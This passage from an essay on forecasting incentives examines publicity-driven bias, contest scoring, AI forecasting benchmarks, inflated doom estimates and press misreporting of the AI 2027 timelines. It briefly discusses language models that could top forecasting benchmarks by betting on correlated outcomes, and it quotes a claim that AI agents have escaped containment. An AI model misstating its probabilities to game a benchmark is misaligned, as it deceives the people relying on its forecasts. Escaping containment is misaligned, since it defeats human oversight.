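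*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers value both accuracy and publicity. A forecaster's pay falls as the error grows, and anyone who names the exact outcome shares a bonus with the others who named it. Forecasters with the same information all state the same number if only accuracy counts, but if only publicity counts, they spread out until the share naming each outcome matches the probability they all assign to it.

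The arrival table used earlier for an imaginary AI system gave 2026 an 8% chance. If a hundred forecasters all believe that table and care only about publicity, about eight will announce 2026, twenty 2027, fifteen 2028, and forty will choose various years after 2030. If more than eight chose 2026, each one's share of the credit would be too small, and some would switch to another year. Newspaper readers would think the forecasters disagreed, even though they all believe the same table.

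To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, whose business depends on publicity, to differ most from the consensus, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for planning, to differ least. On average, the independents' forecasts were 0.82 percentage points from the consensus and the corporations' were 0.37. The type of firm explained only about a tenth of the variation, though, and independents may differ from corporations in other ways, such as the kind of person who goes into business alone.

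Straying from the consensus made the forecasts worse. Over the whole period the consensus beat 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare. But publicity went to each year's winner. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the US Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast. Journalists had little reason to embarrass the losers, who might then have stopped taking part, so a bold forecast that misses in such a survey does the forecaster little harm.

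Laster and colleagues also describe what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the rotating card index where journalists kept phone numbers. A reporter who needs an optimist and a pessimist will call people known for those views, so an extreme forecast can bring a forecaster publicity even if it never comes true. This incentive is stronger for AI dates decades away than for annual growth figures, because the forecaster can give interviews for years before anyone can check the forecast.

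### Ten forecasters and one prize

The contest effect is easier to see with probabilities. Suppose ten forecasters all believe there is a 70% chance that AI will pass an exam by the end of next year. The forecaster with the best Brier score wins a prize, and the organiser breaks ties by drawing lots. The table shows one forecaster's prospects when the other nine say 70%.

| Report | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
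|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.21 |
| 71% | 70% | 0.2101 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

A forecaster who reports honestly ties with the rest and wins one time in ten. A forecaster who alone reports 100% wins whenever AI passes, which is seven times in ten, even though the expected score is much worse. Reporting 71% would win just as often and barely lower the expected score. But the other nine can see this too. Someone will say 72% to beat the 71%, someone else will say 75%, and so on up to 100%.

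It isn't stable for all ten to say 100% either, because they are tied again and anyone who switches to 0% will win alone three times in ten. The contest is stable when seven forecasters say 100% and three say 0%, since each then has a one-in-ten chance of winning and nobody gains by switching. All ten still believe 70%, and their reports average 70%, so a reader who saw every report could work out what they believed, but one who heard only the winner would badly misjudge what any of them thought.

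*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two competing forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. The one at 80% expects to win only a fifth of the time by reporting that honestly, but four-fifths of the time by saying anything above 90%. People do behave like this. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes.

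### More questions, or pay for the score itself

Contests usually have more than one question, which makes reckless exaggeration a poor strategy. Suppose each of several independent events has a 70% chance of happening, and nine contestants say 70% every time while a tenth always says 100%. The tenth wins only if more than 85% of the events happen. The chance of that is 70% with one question, 15% with ten, 4% with twenty, and less than one in a thousand with a hundred.

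Adding more questions to a contest helps less than it seems to. On twenty questions, a contestant can be honest about nineteen, exaggerate on one, and still beat nine identical rivals seven times in ten. The benefit is that the contestant distorts one answer in twenty instead of all of them. Real contestants also differ in skill, and these gaps add up over many questions, so a single exaggerated answer rarely decides the result, though a weak forecaster, who will not win by being accurate, still has a reason to gamble.

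Paying everyone by their own score works better. Suppose each forecaster receives $100 times one minus their Brier score. The honest forecaster expects $79 and the one who says 100% expects $70, whatever the others do. Adding a prize for the best score restores the incentive to exaggerate. With a bonus of just $1, a forecaster who moves from 70% to 71% while the others stay honest loses one cent of score payment on average but gains sixty cents of expected prize money. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled this combination of payments and found that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically push their probabilities toward zero or one.

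Organisers like a single large prize because it is cheap to administer and attracts attention. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others' average. In the example with ten forecasters, the one who says 100% has a 9.1% chance of winning instead of 10%. The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. On one question, even a perfect forecaster facing nine hopeless ones would win only 20% of the time. If organisers hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most, the best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of questions grows, provided the events are independent.

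### When the questions share a cause

AI systems are now also ranked on forecasting benchmarks, where the questions are often far from independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. A system that reported its actual probabilities would average over both outcomes. If it instead answered as though one candidate were certain to win, it would score very well or very badly, and would be much more likely to top the ranking.

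Paleka and colleagues prove the point with a toy example. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one landing heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, and then flips the chosen coin many times. A calibrated forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every flip, while one gambler always says 67% and another always says 33%. The paper uses the logarithmic score, but on the Brier scale, where lower is better, the gambler who guessed right averages 0.22, the calibrated forecaster 0.25 and the gambler who guessed wrong 0.33. Each gambler's expected score is 0.28, worse than the calibrated forecaster's, yet given enough flips the calibrated forecaster almost never comes first. Adding questions, which here are flips, lowers the calibrated forecaster's chance of winning because it removes the luck that might have let them win.

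It is unclear whether today's systems make coordinated bets across questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that language models are not very consistent from one question to the next, which would make this difficult. But chance can produce the same result. If developers enter many models with different leanings, the one that happened to lean the right way will come top and look the most skilful.

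Human forecasters of AI face a similar problem, since test scores, revenue and automation in 2028 all depend partly on whether progress speeds up or stalls. Someone who correctly assumed rapid progress could get forty questions right from that one assumption. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that one big event affects only one of them. They also quote the winner of a 2022 human forecasting contest, who estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being right divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. Ottaviani and Sørensen's contestants maximise almost exactly this quantity.

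### What company leaders gain from an early date

The head of an AI company does not quite fit any of these models. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out forecasters who profit when people act on the forecast, and in their basic model nobody can influence the outcome. A chief executive who forecasts an early date for human-level AI may attract investors, as well as recruits who want to be there when it happens. Their money and work could bring the date closer.

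A small extension of the Brier algebra shows what this does to a stated probability. Suppose a leader believes that a milestone has probability *p* of arriving by 2028, and gains steadily from stating a higher number, up to a benefit *b* for claiming certainty. Suppose too that a bad forecast costs the leader *k* times its Brier score. The best number to state is then:

stated probability = *p* + *b* / 2*k*

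If *b* is 0.4 times *k*, the leader adds 20 points, so a belief of 30% becomes 50% and a belief of 60% becomes 80%. Unlike the researcher in the contest, the leader always raises the number, whatever the consensus is. Investors could subtract the 20 points if they knew *b* and *k*, but they have to guess. The penalty is probably small in practice, because the investment arrives this year and the forecast is checked several years later, if anyone remembers to check it.

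Some pressures work the other way. Early dates may alarm regulators, and companies need accurate forecasts for their own use because they must order chips and data centres years ahead. An outsider might therefore learn more from a company's spending than from its chief executive's interviews, although the spending is also partly meant to impress investors.

In Laster and colleagues' data, economists at industrial corporations stayed close to the consensus, but they were mostly advising colleagues. An AI leader's publicly forecast date works more like an independent forecaster's advertising. A better comparison may be Takatoshi Ito's 1990 finding that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Laster and colleagues found no such lean in growth forecasts, perhaps because few firms gained much more than others from a strong economy. Ito could not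 tell whether the forecasters were bending their numbers deliberately or believed what suited them, and the same doubt applies to AI. Many people joined AI companies because they already expected rapid progress, so an early date from one of them could be deliberate shading, sincere overclaiming or an accurate report of inside knowledge. Only the scored record of their forecasts can show whether AI leaders have been too optimistic.

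### Low odds can be enough

People who warn of disaster want to change what governments do. They have a reason to overstate the risk, because a minister is less likely to act on 1% than on a higher number. Forecasters can also shade their number toward what their audience believes. At an AI safety workshop, where a high p(doom) signals commitment, someone who believes 5% might be tempted to say 10%. In an economics department that considers the subject science fiction, the same person might say 2%.

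Inflating the number to get a government to act confuses how likely the disaster is with whether it is worth preventing. People insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. The simple decision rule is to act if the probability times the loss exceeds the cost of acting:

act if *p* × loss > cost

If a disaster would cost $50 trillion and a safety measure would prevent it for $100 billion, the measure is worth having at any probability above 0.2%. At 1%, the expected loss is $500 billion. A campaigner who believes the probability is 1% can say so, add that anything above 0.2% would justify the measure, and win the argument without exaggerating.

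If the campaigner says 20% instead, the minister will reach the same decision about this measure but may make a bad one about the next. At 20%, spending up to $10 trillion to prevent the disaster looks worthwhile, but the campaigner's real belief justifies $500 billion at most. The minister may also count the severity twice, by multiplying the loss by a probability the campaigner has already raised because the disaster would be so terrible. Opponents of regulation can make the reverse mistake by reporting a lower probability because they think the law is too expensive.

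Most real measures only reduce a risk, so the rule should use the reduction in probability rather than the whole probability. If the $100 billion measure removed only a tenth of the danger, someone who believed 1% would expect it to save $50 billion, which is less than it costs. The temptation to say 3% is greatest here, because the measure would then seem worth the money. An honest campaigner would have to look for a better measure, or argue that the loss would be larger than $50 trillion.

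That argument is easy to make about extinction, and it shows a weakness in the rule. If the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any expense, so the rule does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable estimates. For cheap measures, though, a precise estimate is less necessary because the minister only has to judge whether the probability is above a threshold.

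Warners don't have to overstate the odds of disaster to justify a cheap precaution, though some who did might later defend it as the right mistake to make. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even if extinction counted as a loss of only $50 trillion, a risk of 0.2% would be enough to justify spending $100 billion on a measure that removed it entirely, and both medians are above that. If the measure removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 2%, and only the experts' median would be above it. A campaigner who wanted the superforecasters' support could then cut the cost of the measure, make it more effective, or convince them that the danger is greater than they think.

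## How the press turns a range of dates into a single date

A forecaster who gives an honest estimate still has little control over what the public hears. Most people learn about AI forecasts from the news, where reporters choose whom to call, editors write the headlines, and a set of probabilities spread over twenty years is often reduced to one date. Psychologists have found mixed evidence that readers want certainty, so reader demand may not explain this simplification.

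### What people reward in an adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought an adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many calls they believed the adviser had got right. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume someone who sounds surer knows more.

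The advantage can disappear when a mistake comes to light. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), students read a courtroom transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. They found the sure witness more credible, unless the transcript showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, in which case they trusted the uncertain witness more. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), a prosecution witness who erred but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error. The study had only 48 participants, but a second one with 103 found the same reversal. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) concludes that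 people who see evidence of a witness's calibration rely on it more than on confidence or accuracy alone.

But some kinds of confidence escape the penalty. In an experiment in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs, with a share of a prize draw depending on the partner's score. Half of them read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of players in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, one sprawling across the chairs and speaking boldly, the other hunched and timid. Everyone then learned that both candidates had done badly in practice.

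| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before the scores | Chose the confident candidate after the scores |
|---|---|---|
| In a written claim about the practice round | 68% | 40% |
| In posture and voice only | 69% | 67% |

A later experiment suggests that the difference depends on whether listeners can connect the confidence to a claim. Tenney and colleagues showed 536 people identical videos of two men tapping at a tablet, one briskly and one hesitantly. Some viewers thought the men were taking the emotion test, and others thought they were rating products. After the bad scores came out, the brisk man kept the support of 63% of those who thought he had been rating products, but only 47% of those who thought they had watched him take the test.

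A chief executive who confidently describes a transformed world on stage is roughly like the person with the confident posture in the experiments, while a researcher who puts "2027" on the cover of a report is like the person who made a written claim. The experiments probably understate the executive's advantage, because every participant saw the scores within minutes, whereas few newspaper readers ever see an AI forecaster's scores.

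Experiments suggest that people don't dislike uncertainty in the forecast itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, more of them picked the adviser whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception, that people disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found in all but one study that people leaned toward using an adviser's estimate over their own when it came with a confidence interval.

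The two sets of findings are compatible. An audience may accept percentages and still prefer the adviser whose percentages are closer to 0 or 100. A forecaster who says "my middle estimate is 2029, and I'd be surprised if it came before 2027 or after 2045" should lose little trust by giving the range, though a rival who is sure of 2027 may still win more. Editors therefore can't easily justify dropping a range by saying that readers would distrust it. They might argue instead that a range attracts fewer readers, but these experiments can't settle that because the participants already had the advice in front of them.

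### Who gets remembered

The press also chooses which forecasters to quote, often after the event. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economic forecasters to argue that having correctly predicted something extreme can be a sign of poor judgment. In the survey, the analyst who predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes correctly (six) had the worst overall accuracy. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the rest, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the final period because he expected high inflation when few others did. He had visited a maker of $250 jeans who couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous periods,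 Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people forecast AI, and the field makes a startling leap in one year out of ten. Ninety of the forecasters are careful, and each foresees one leap in five. The other ten are enthusiasts who predict a leap every year, so they are wrong nine years out of ten. When a leap comes, 18 careful forecasters and all ten enthusiasts will have predicted it. The enthusiasts are a tenth of the forecasters but more than a third of those whom reporters can credit with a correct prediction. If a second leap follows a year later, about four careful forecasters will have predicted both, along with all ten enthusiasts.

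A reviewer on the investors' blog Daily Speculations complained that Denrell and Fang used only three years of data, from 2002 to 2005, and an odd measure that was bound to be associated with large errors. The first complaint is fair, since three years in one economy is too little evidence for a general rule. The second is weaker, because people who make many extreme forecasts will naturally have both hits and misses, which is why we shouldn't judge them by their hits. Denrell also says the survey's forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but work by Laster and colleagues on a similar newsletter suggests that some economists do shape such forecasts for publicity.

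People who were right early about AI were not necessarily lucky. Denrell and Fang's forecasters were predicting interest rates and inflation, which rise and fall. But if AI improves steadily and the consensus keeps underestimating it, bold forecasters can be right repeatedly for good reasons. In July 2022, Eli Lifland, one of the five writers of *AI 2027*, reported that the crowd's forecasts and Lifland's own had badly underestimated progress on two well-known tests of AI. Telling skill from luck requires looking at all of a person's forecasts, including predicted leaps that never came.

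Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasters only on dramatic events can make even an ideal forecaster look worse than a foolish one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that average zero, with two-thirds of the variation due to unforeseeable luck. The ideal forecaster knows everything else. An "extremist" knows just as much but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is larger than almost any outcome. Both are scored by their average error, and a lower score is better.

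| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: knows all that anyone could know | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist: ideal forecast plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is about four times worse than the ideal forecaster overall but scores better on the most extreme outcomes. Those outcomes were extreme partly through luck, so an honest forecast will usually have fallen short of them. Anyone who waits for a catastrophe and then asks who saw it coming is judging forecasters only on the most extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues list examples from the press, including *The Guardian*'s 2009 headline after the financial crisis, "He told us so". Judging forecasters this way can also hurt those who gave no alarm. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in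 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The scientists were cleared in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues advise grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. This means taking every time someone predicted disaster and counting how many disasters followed. Some scoring rules give extreme events extra weight without rewarding exaggeration, but they need full probabilities. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to fix the comparison when forecasters have given only a single figure, such as a year.

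Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, owes part of his reputation to an August 2021 essay predicting what AI would look like by 2026. On the *AI 2027* page, he and his colleagues say the essay "got many things wrong" but was surprisingly successful overall, and they list correct predictions such as restrictions on chip exports and $100 million training runs. In explaining why people listen to him, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) mentioned two of the essay's correct predictions and none of its errors.

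### A scenario named after a year

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to write software without human help, speed up its own development and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. In one of its two endings, governments and companies slow down and humanity survives. In the other, they race on and AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030. The writers said that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that they wanted to be as concrete as possible even though this meant describing one of many possible futures. They said their goal was predictive accuracy and called the scenario their best guess.

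A footnote to that phrase disclosed that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario, which depicted something like their mode. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it engaging, was more direct on launch day. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI starts rapidly improving itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

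AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the year artificial general intelligence would arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table is approximate because it is based on their later statement that their medians had moved by "about 1.5 years".

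| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

So when the drafting began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median as well as the year of the story. By publication it was a year early for him and four years early for Lifland. (Both had once expected a much longer wait. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's had been around 2070 in 2018.)

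A scenario needs a date, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But a reader who hears that 2027 is the most likely year could easily think that arrival in 2027 is likely. The most likely year in the arrival table earlier in this report had a probability of only 20%. "Best guess" is even more confusing, since many people would use it for a middle estimate.

On 22 November 2025, almost eight months after publication, the authors added the paragraph about modes and medians, mentioned earlier, near the top of the page. They began by saying that they did not know exactly when such AI would be built, and they described their medians only as "somewhat longer". Those two words linked to an explanation of right-skewed histograms, which have a long tail on the right. Arrival dates have this shape because AI can't arrive before today but could take many decades, and the long tail makes the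 median later than the mode. The explanation was correct, but by then the title had been circulating since the spring, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, had apparently referred to the scenario in an interview.

### The end of humanity, delayed

At the end of December 2025 the same group released a new model of AI progress, with a website where visitors could change the assumptions. News stories followed within days. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Irish Examiner ran the same text as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described a revised "doom timeline". eWeek wrote that Kokotajlo and his collaborators were "backpedaling". The business magazine Inc., in a story that a blog reposted as *AI Expert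 Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. He had not predicted that. The scenario has two endings, and the worse one comes three years after that date.

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. Several newspapers had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Several had also compared the old mode with a new median, or with the model's output when every input was set to its median. The imaginary forecaster in the arrival table had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029, so a reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next would announce a two-year delay even though the forecaster hadn't changed any probabilities.

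Running a model with the median value of each input often gives a different date from the median of its forecasts. If an AI system needs two independent breakthroughs, and each has an even chance of arriving by 2030, then putting both medians into the model gives 2030. But there is only a 25% chance that both will have arrived by then, so the median date for the system is later.

Four newspapers also credited Kokotajlo with a forecast that used Lifland's settings. The website showed this forecast by default, with a note in the top left corner identifying the settings as Lifland's. The *Guardian*, for example, put the arrival of AI that can code autonomously in the early 2030s. That fits Lifland's median at the time, early 2032, but not Kokotajlo's, late 2029.

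A reader who took 2027 from the title and 2034, the new date for superintelligence, from the newspaper would infer a delay of seven years, but around two-thirds of that was an artefact of the comparison. About one year comes from starting at Kokotajlo's mode instead of his median. Another three and a half come from ending at a date for a more advanced milestone, apparently produced with Lifland's settings. The other two and a half or so are a real change, since Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. This split is approximate because the milestones do not match exactly.

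The headlines were still right about the direction of the change. Kokotajlo had posted in November 2025 that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, and that they were now "a bit longer still". The *Guardian* reporter quoted this and added that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected it to take longer. Readers who got past the headline had a fair chance of understanding what had happened. eWeek tried to include the same caveat but wrongly called 2027 a "central estimate", when it was the mode of a skewed distribution.

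The authors accept part of the blame. They call the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They also changed the website to open on Kokotajlo's settings. One reader commented that forecasters might have fewer such problems if they used consistent words for probabilities, as in Sherman Kent's chart. That would help with "likely", but not with a year in a title, which has no probability attached.

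In the same articles, the *Guardian* text and eWeek both reported a caveat from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, along with his date. He had said that an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an internal goal, adding, "We may totally fail at this goal." His caveat was short and reporters could quote it as it stood, whereas the most important caveat to *AI 2027* was in a footnote. Altman also gave up very little by adding it, since a goal that a company may totally fail to reach is hardly a forecast, while Kokotajlo and Lifland published numbers that anyone could hold against them.

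### 2027 "after all"

About three months after pushing their dates back, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Their main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of the coding tasks that AI could handle was growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half.

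The January stories presented Kokotajlo's change of mind as part of a wider loss of faith in early dates. The *Guardian* quoted Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*, saying that many other people had also been moving their timelines later. That may have been a fair description of opinion at the time, but it gave readers the impression that the sceptics were winning, when forecasts were about to move earlier again.

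The next big change came on 10 November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues published their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose full title goes on, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Looks Like" is a weak hedge, and the text is more careful. It calls a superhuman AI researcher only "likely" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. For AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone in the table above, it gives a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. Lifland and colleagues might say that the title refers to the first milestone, which they do think is more likely than not.

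No newspaper wrote that title. It gives one year without the probability, much as the headlines did in January. "After all" also suggests that the authors had forecast 2027, abandoned it and then been proved right. In a paragraph they added to *AI 2027* a year earlier, they had asked readers not to think of 2027 that way.

The press is responsible for the false prediction that the world would end in April 2027, and for attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo when the website labelled them as Lifland's. Newspapers would probably have reported a "delay" even if the scenario had been called *AI 2028*, because the medians had moved. But the authors chose a year for the title that was earlier than both medians in the table, put the explanation in a footnote, and used a bare year again in November 2026, when they knew from experience how people would read it. These choices brought them a great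 deal of attention, and they would say that the urgency of the subject justified seeking it. A title giving a range of 2026 to 2050 would probably have drawn fewer readers. But putting the medians in a subtitle would have lost them few readers, if Gaertig and Simmons are right about how people respond to ranges.

The forecast behind the November title depends on nobody slowing AI down, yet the same update calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice and 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met. But a reporter who judged it by the title in January 2028 would call it a failed prediction.

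## How missed forecasts are explained away

Lifland and colleagues would have a fair answer to that reporter, because they wrote the condition into the forecast before anyone knew the outcome. Most forecasters who miss stated no such condition and have to explain the miss afterwards. Some of these explanations are good, and if the public rejected them all, it would punish sound forecasters along with careless ones.

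In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a 2011 chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections to judging analysts by whether they were right instead of by how they reasoned. They present these as practical difficulties with keeping score, but forecasters can also use most of them as a defence after a miss.

### When the defence is sound

**Self-negating forecasts.** A warning can prevent what it predicts. Tetlock and Mellers mention Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Organisations repaired their systems, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were the reason. Saying that a warning worked is a sound defence if people acted on it, and a stronger one if those who ignored it fared worse, but it is an excuse if nobody acted. The late-2025 essay *How I hope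 the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* imagines believers in rapid AI progress explaining a disappointing few years by saying that safety work held the technology back. To support that claim, they would need to name a system that a company held back and show what it could do.

**Self-fulfilling forecasts.** An unsound forecast can also come true because people acted on it. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that harsh measures against a group wrongly believed to support the Taliban could drive it to do so. People use this objection more often to explain away a rival's correct forecast than their own wrong one. It is fair only if the forecaster had power over the outcome, as a chief executive has over how the company's staff work.

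**Outside shocks** account for two of the seven objections. A war or a crash can make a sound analysis look wrong or a far-fetched theory look right, so a forecaster who blames shocks for misses should be just as ready to credit them for hits. A stated probability should already allow for shocks. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of the remaining 10% was for events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. If such a war caused a miss, the forecast would still count, with a Brier score of 0.81, because he had already allowed for that risk. Only someone who had said "unless there is a war" could fairly ask to have the forecast set aside.

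**Arbitrary time frames.** Tetlock and Mellers describe an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991. They ask whether to call the expert wrong or to praise someone who came so much closer than the consensus. With probabilities at more than one deadline, both are possible. The numbers here are invented:

| Question asked in 1988 | Expert said | Consensus said | Expert's Brier score | Consensus Brier score |
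|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up by the end of 1993? | 20% | 2% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Break-up by the end of 1998? | 70% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The expert did badly on the shorter deadline but still beat the consensus on both deadlines. The objection that a deadline was arbitrary is sound when a critic picked the date, but much weaker when the forecaster did.

**"Right but off on timing."** This excuse is not among the seven, but Tetlock and Mellers describe forecasters using it to defend a bad early call they can't retreat from. They also warn that managers might inflate accuracy scores by reclassifying errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing". The defence is sound if the forecaster gives a new date and the delay is short compared with the original wait, but it weakens with repetition. According to the essay on the AI bubble, Elon Musk has said every year since about 2018 that Tesla's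 cars would reach full autonomy, or something close to it, in about a year. A predictable delay is less harmful because readers can correct for it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) suggests that someone who took AI company leaders' six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, although the top of that range is three times the original forecast.

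A conditional forecast can't be judged right or wrong if its condition isn't met. That is fair if the forecaster named the condition in advance and said who would decide whether it was met. Lifland and colleagues worded their forecast carefully, but they assumed no "substantial" slowdown, which is open to interpretation. If a company paused its training for two months, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether that was enough to void the forecast.

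**"I made the right mistake."** Underestimating an enemy can be far worse than overestimating one, so an analyst may think it reasonable to exaggerate the threat. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons but differ in which mistakes they tolerate. One raises the alarm on faint evidence, another only on strong evidence, and the third weighs false alarms and missed threats equally. Someone who raised too many alarms can fairly reply that they had set a low threshold, if they had said so. That reply defends the decision to sound an alarm, but it doesn't excuse misstating a probability, as the campaigner in the earlier example did by saying 20% while believing 1%.

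Scoring still has value. Tetlock and Mellers report the argument that rough measures with known limits are much better than none. Over many forecasts, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, so if a forecaster needs a special explanation for most of them, the problem is probably not luck.

### Three tests

The same explanation can be a sound defence or an excuse, and one useful test is whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. A forecaster who writes "unless there is a war" in 2025 accepts a narrower, less impressive claim in return for the protection, while one who adds it in 2027, after the forecast has missed, gives up nothing.

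Readers can also test a defence by asking whether the speaker would accept it from a rival. An optimist may say that AI was ready on time but businesses were slow to adopt it. A sceptic who predicted stagnation may say that the analysis was sound except for one breakthrough nobody could have foreseen. Anyone who accepts only one of these defences should be able to explain why without mentioning which side the speaker is on.

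The last test is whether the reinterpreted claim still rules anything out. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest dramatic thing, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does the next one. He recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents escaping containment and solving Millennium problems as the signs that it was time to panic. He says these things have now happened and that he has changed his mind. People who keep deferring in this way have no fixed list of signs, so no event can show that their view was mistaken.

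### "90 percent of the code"

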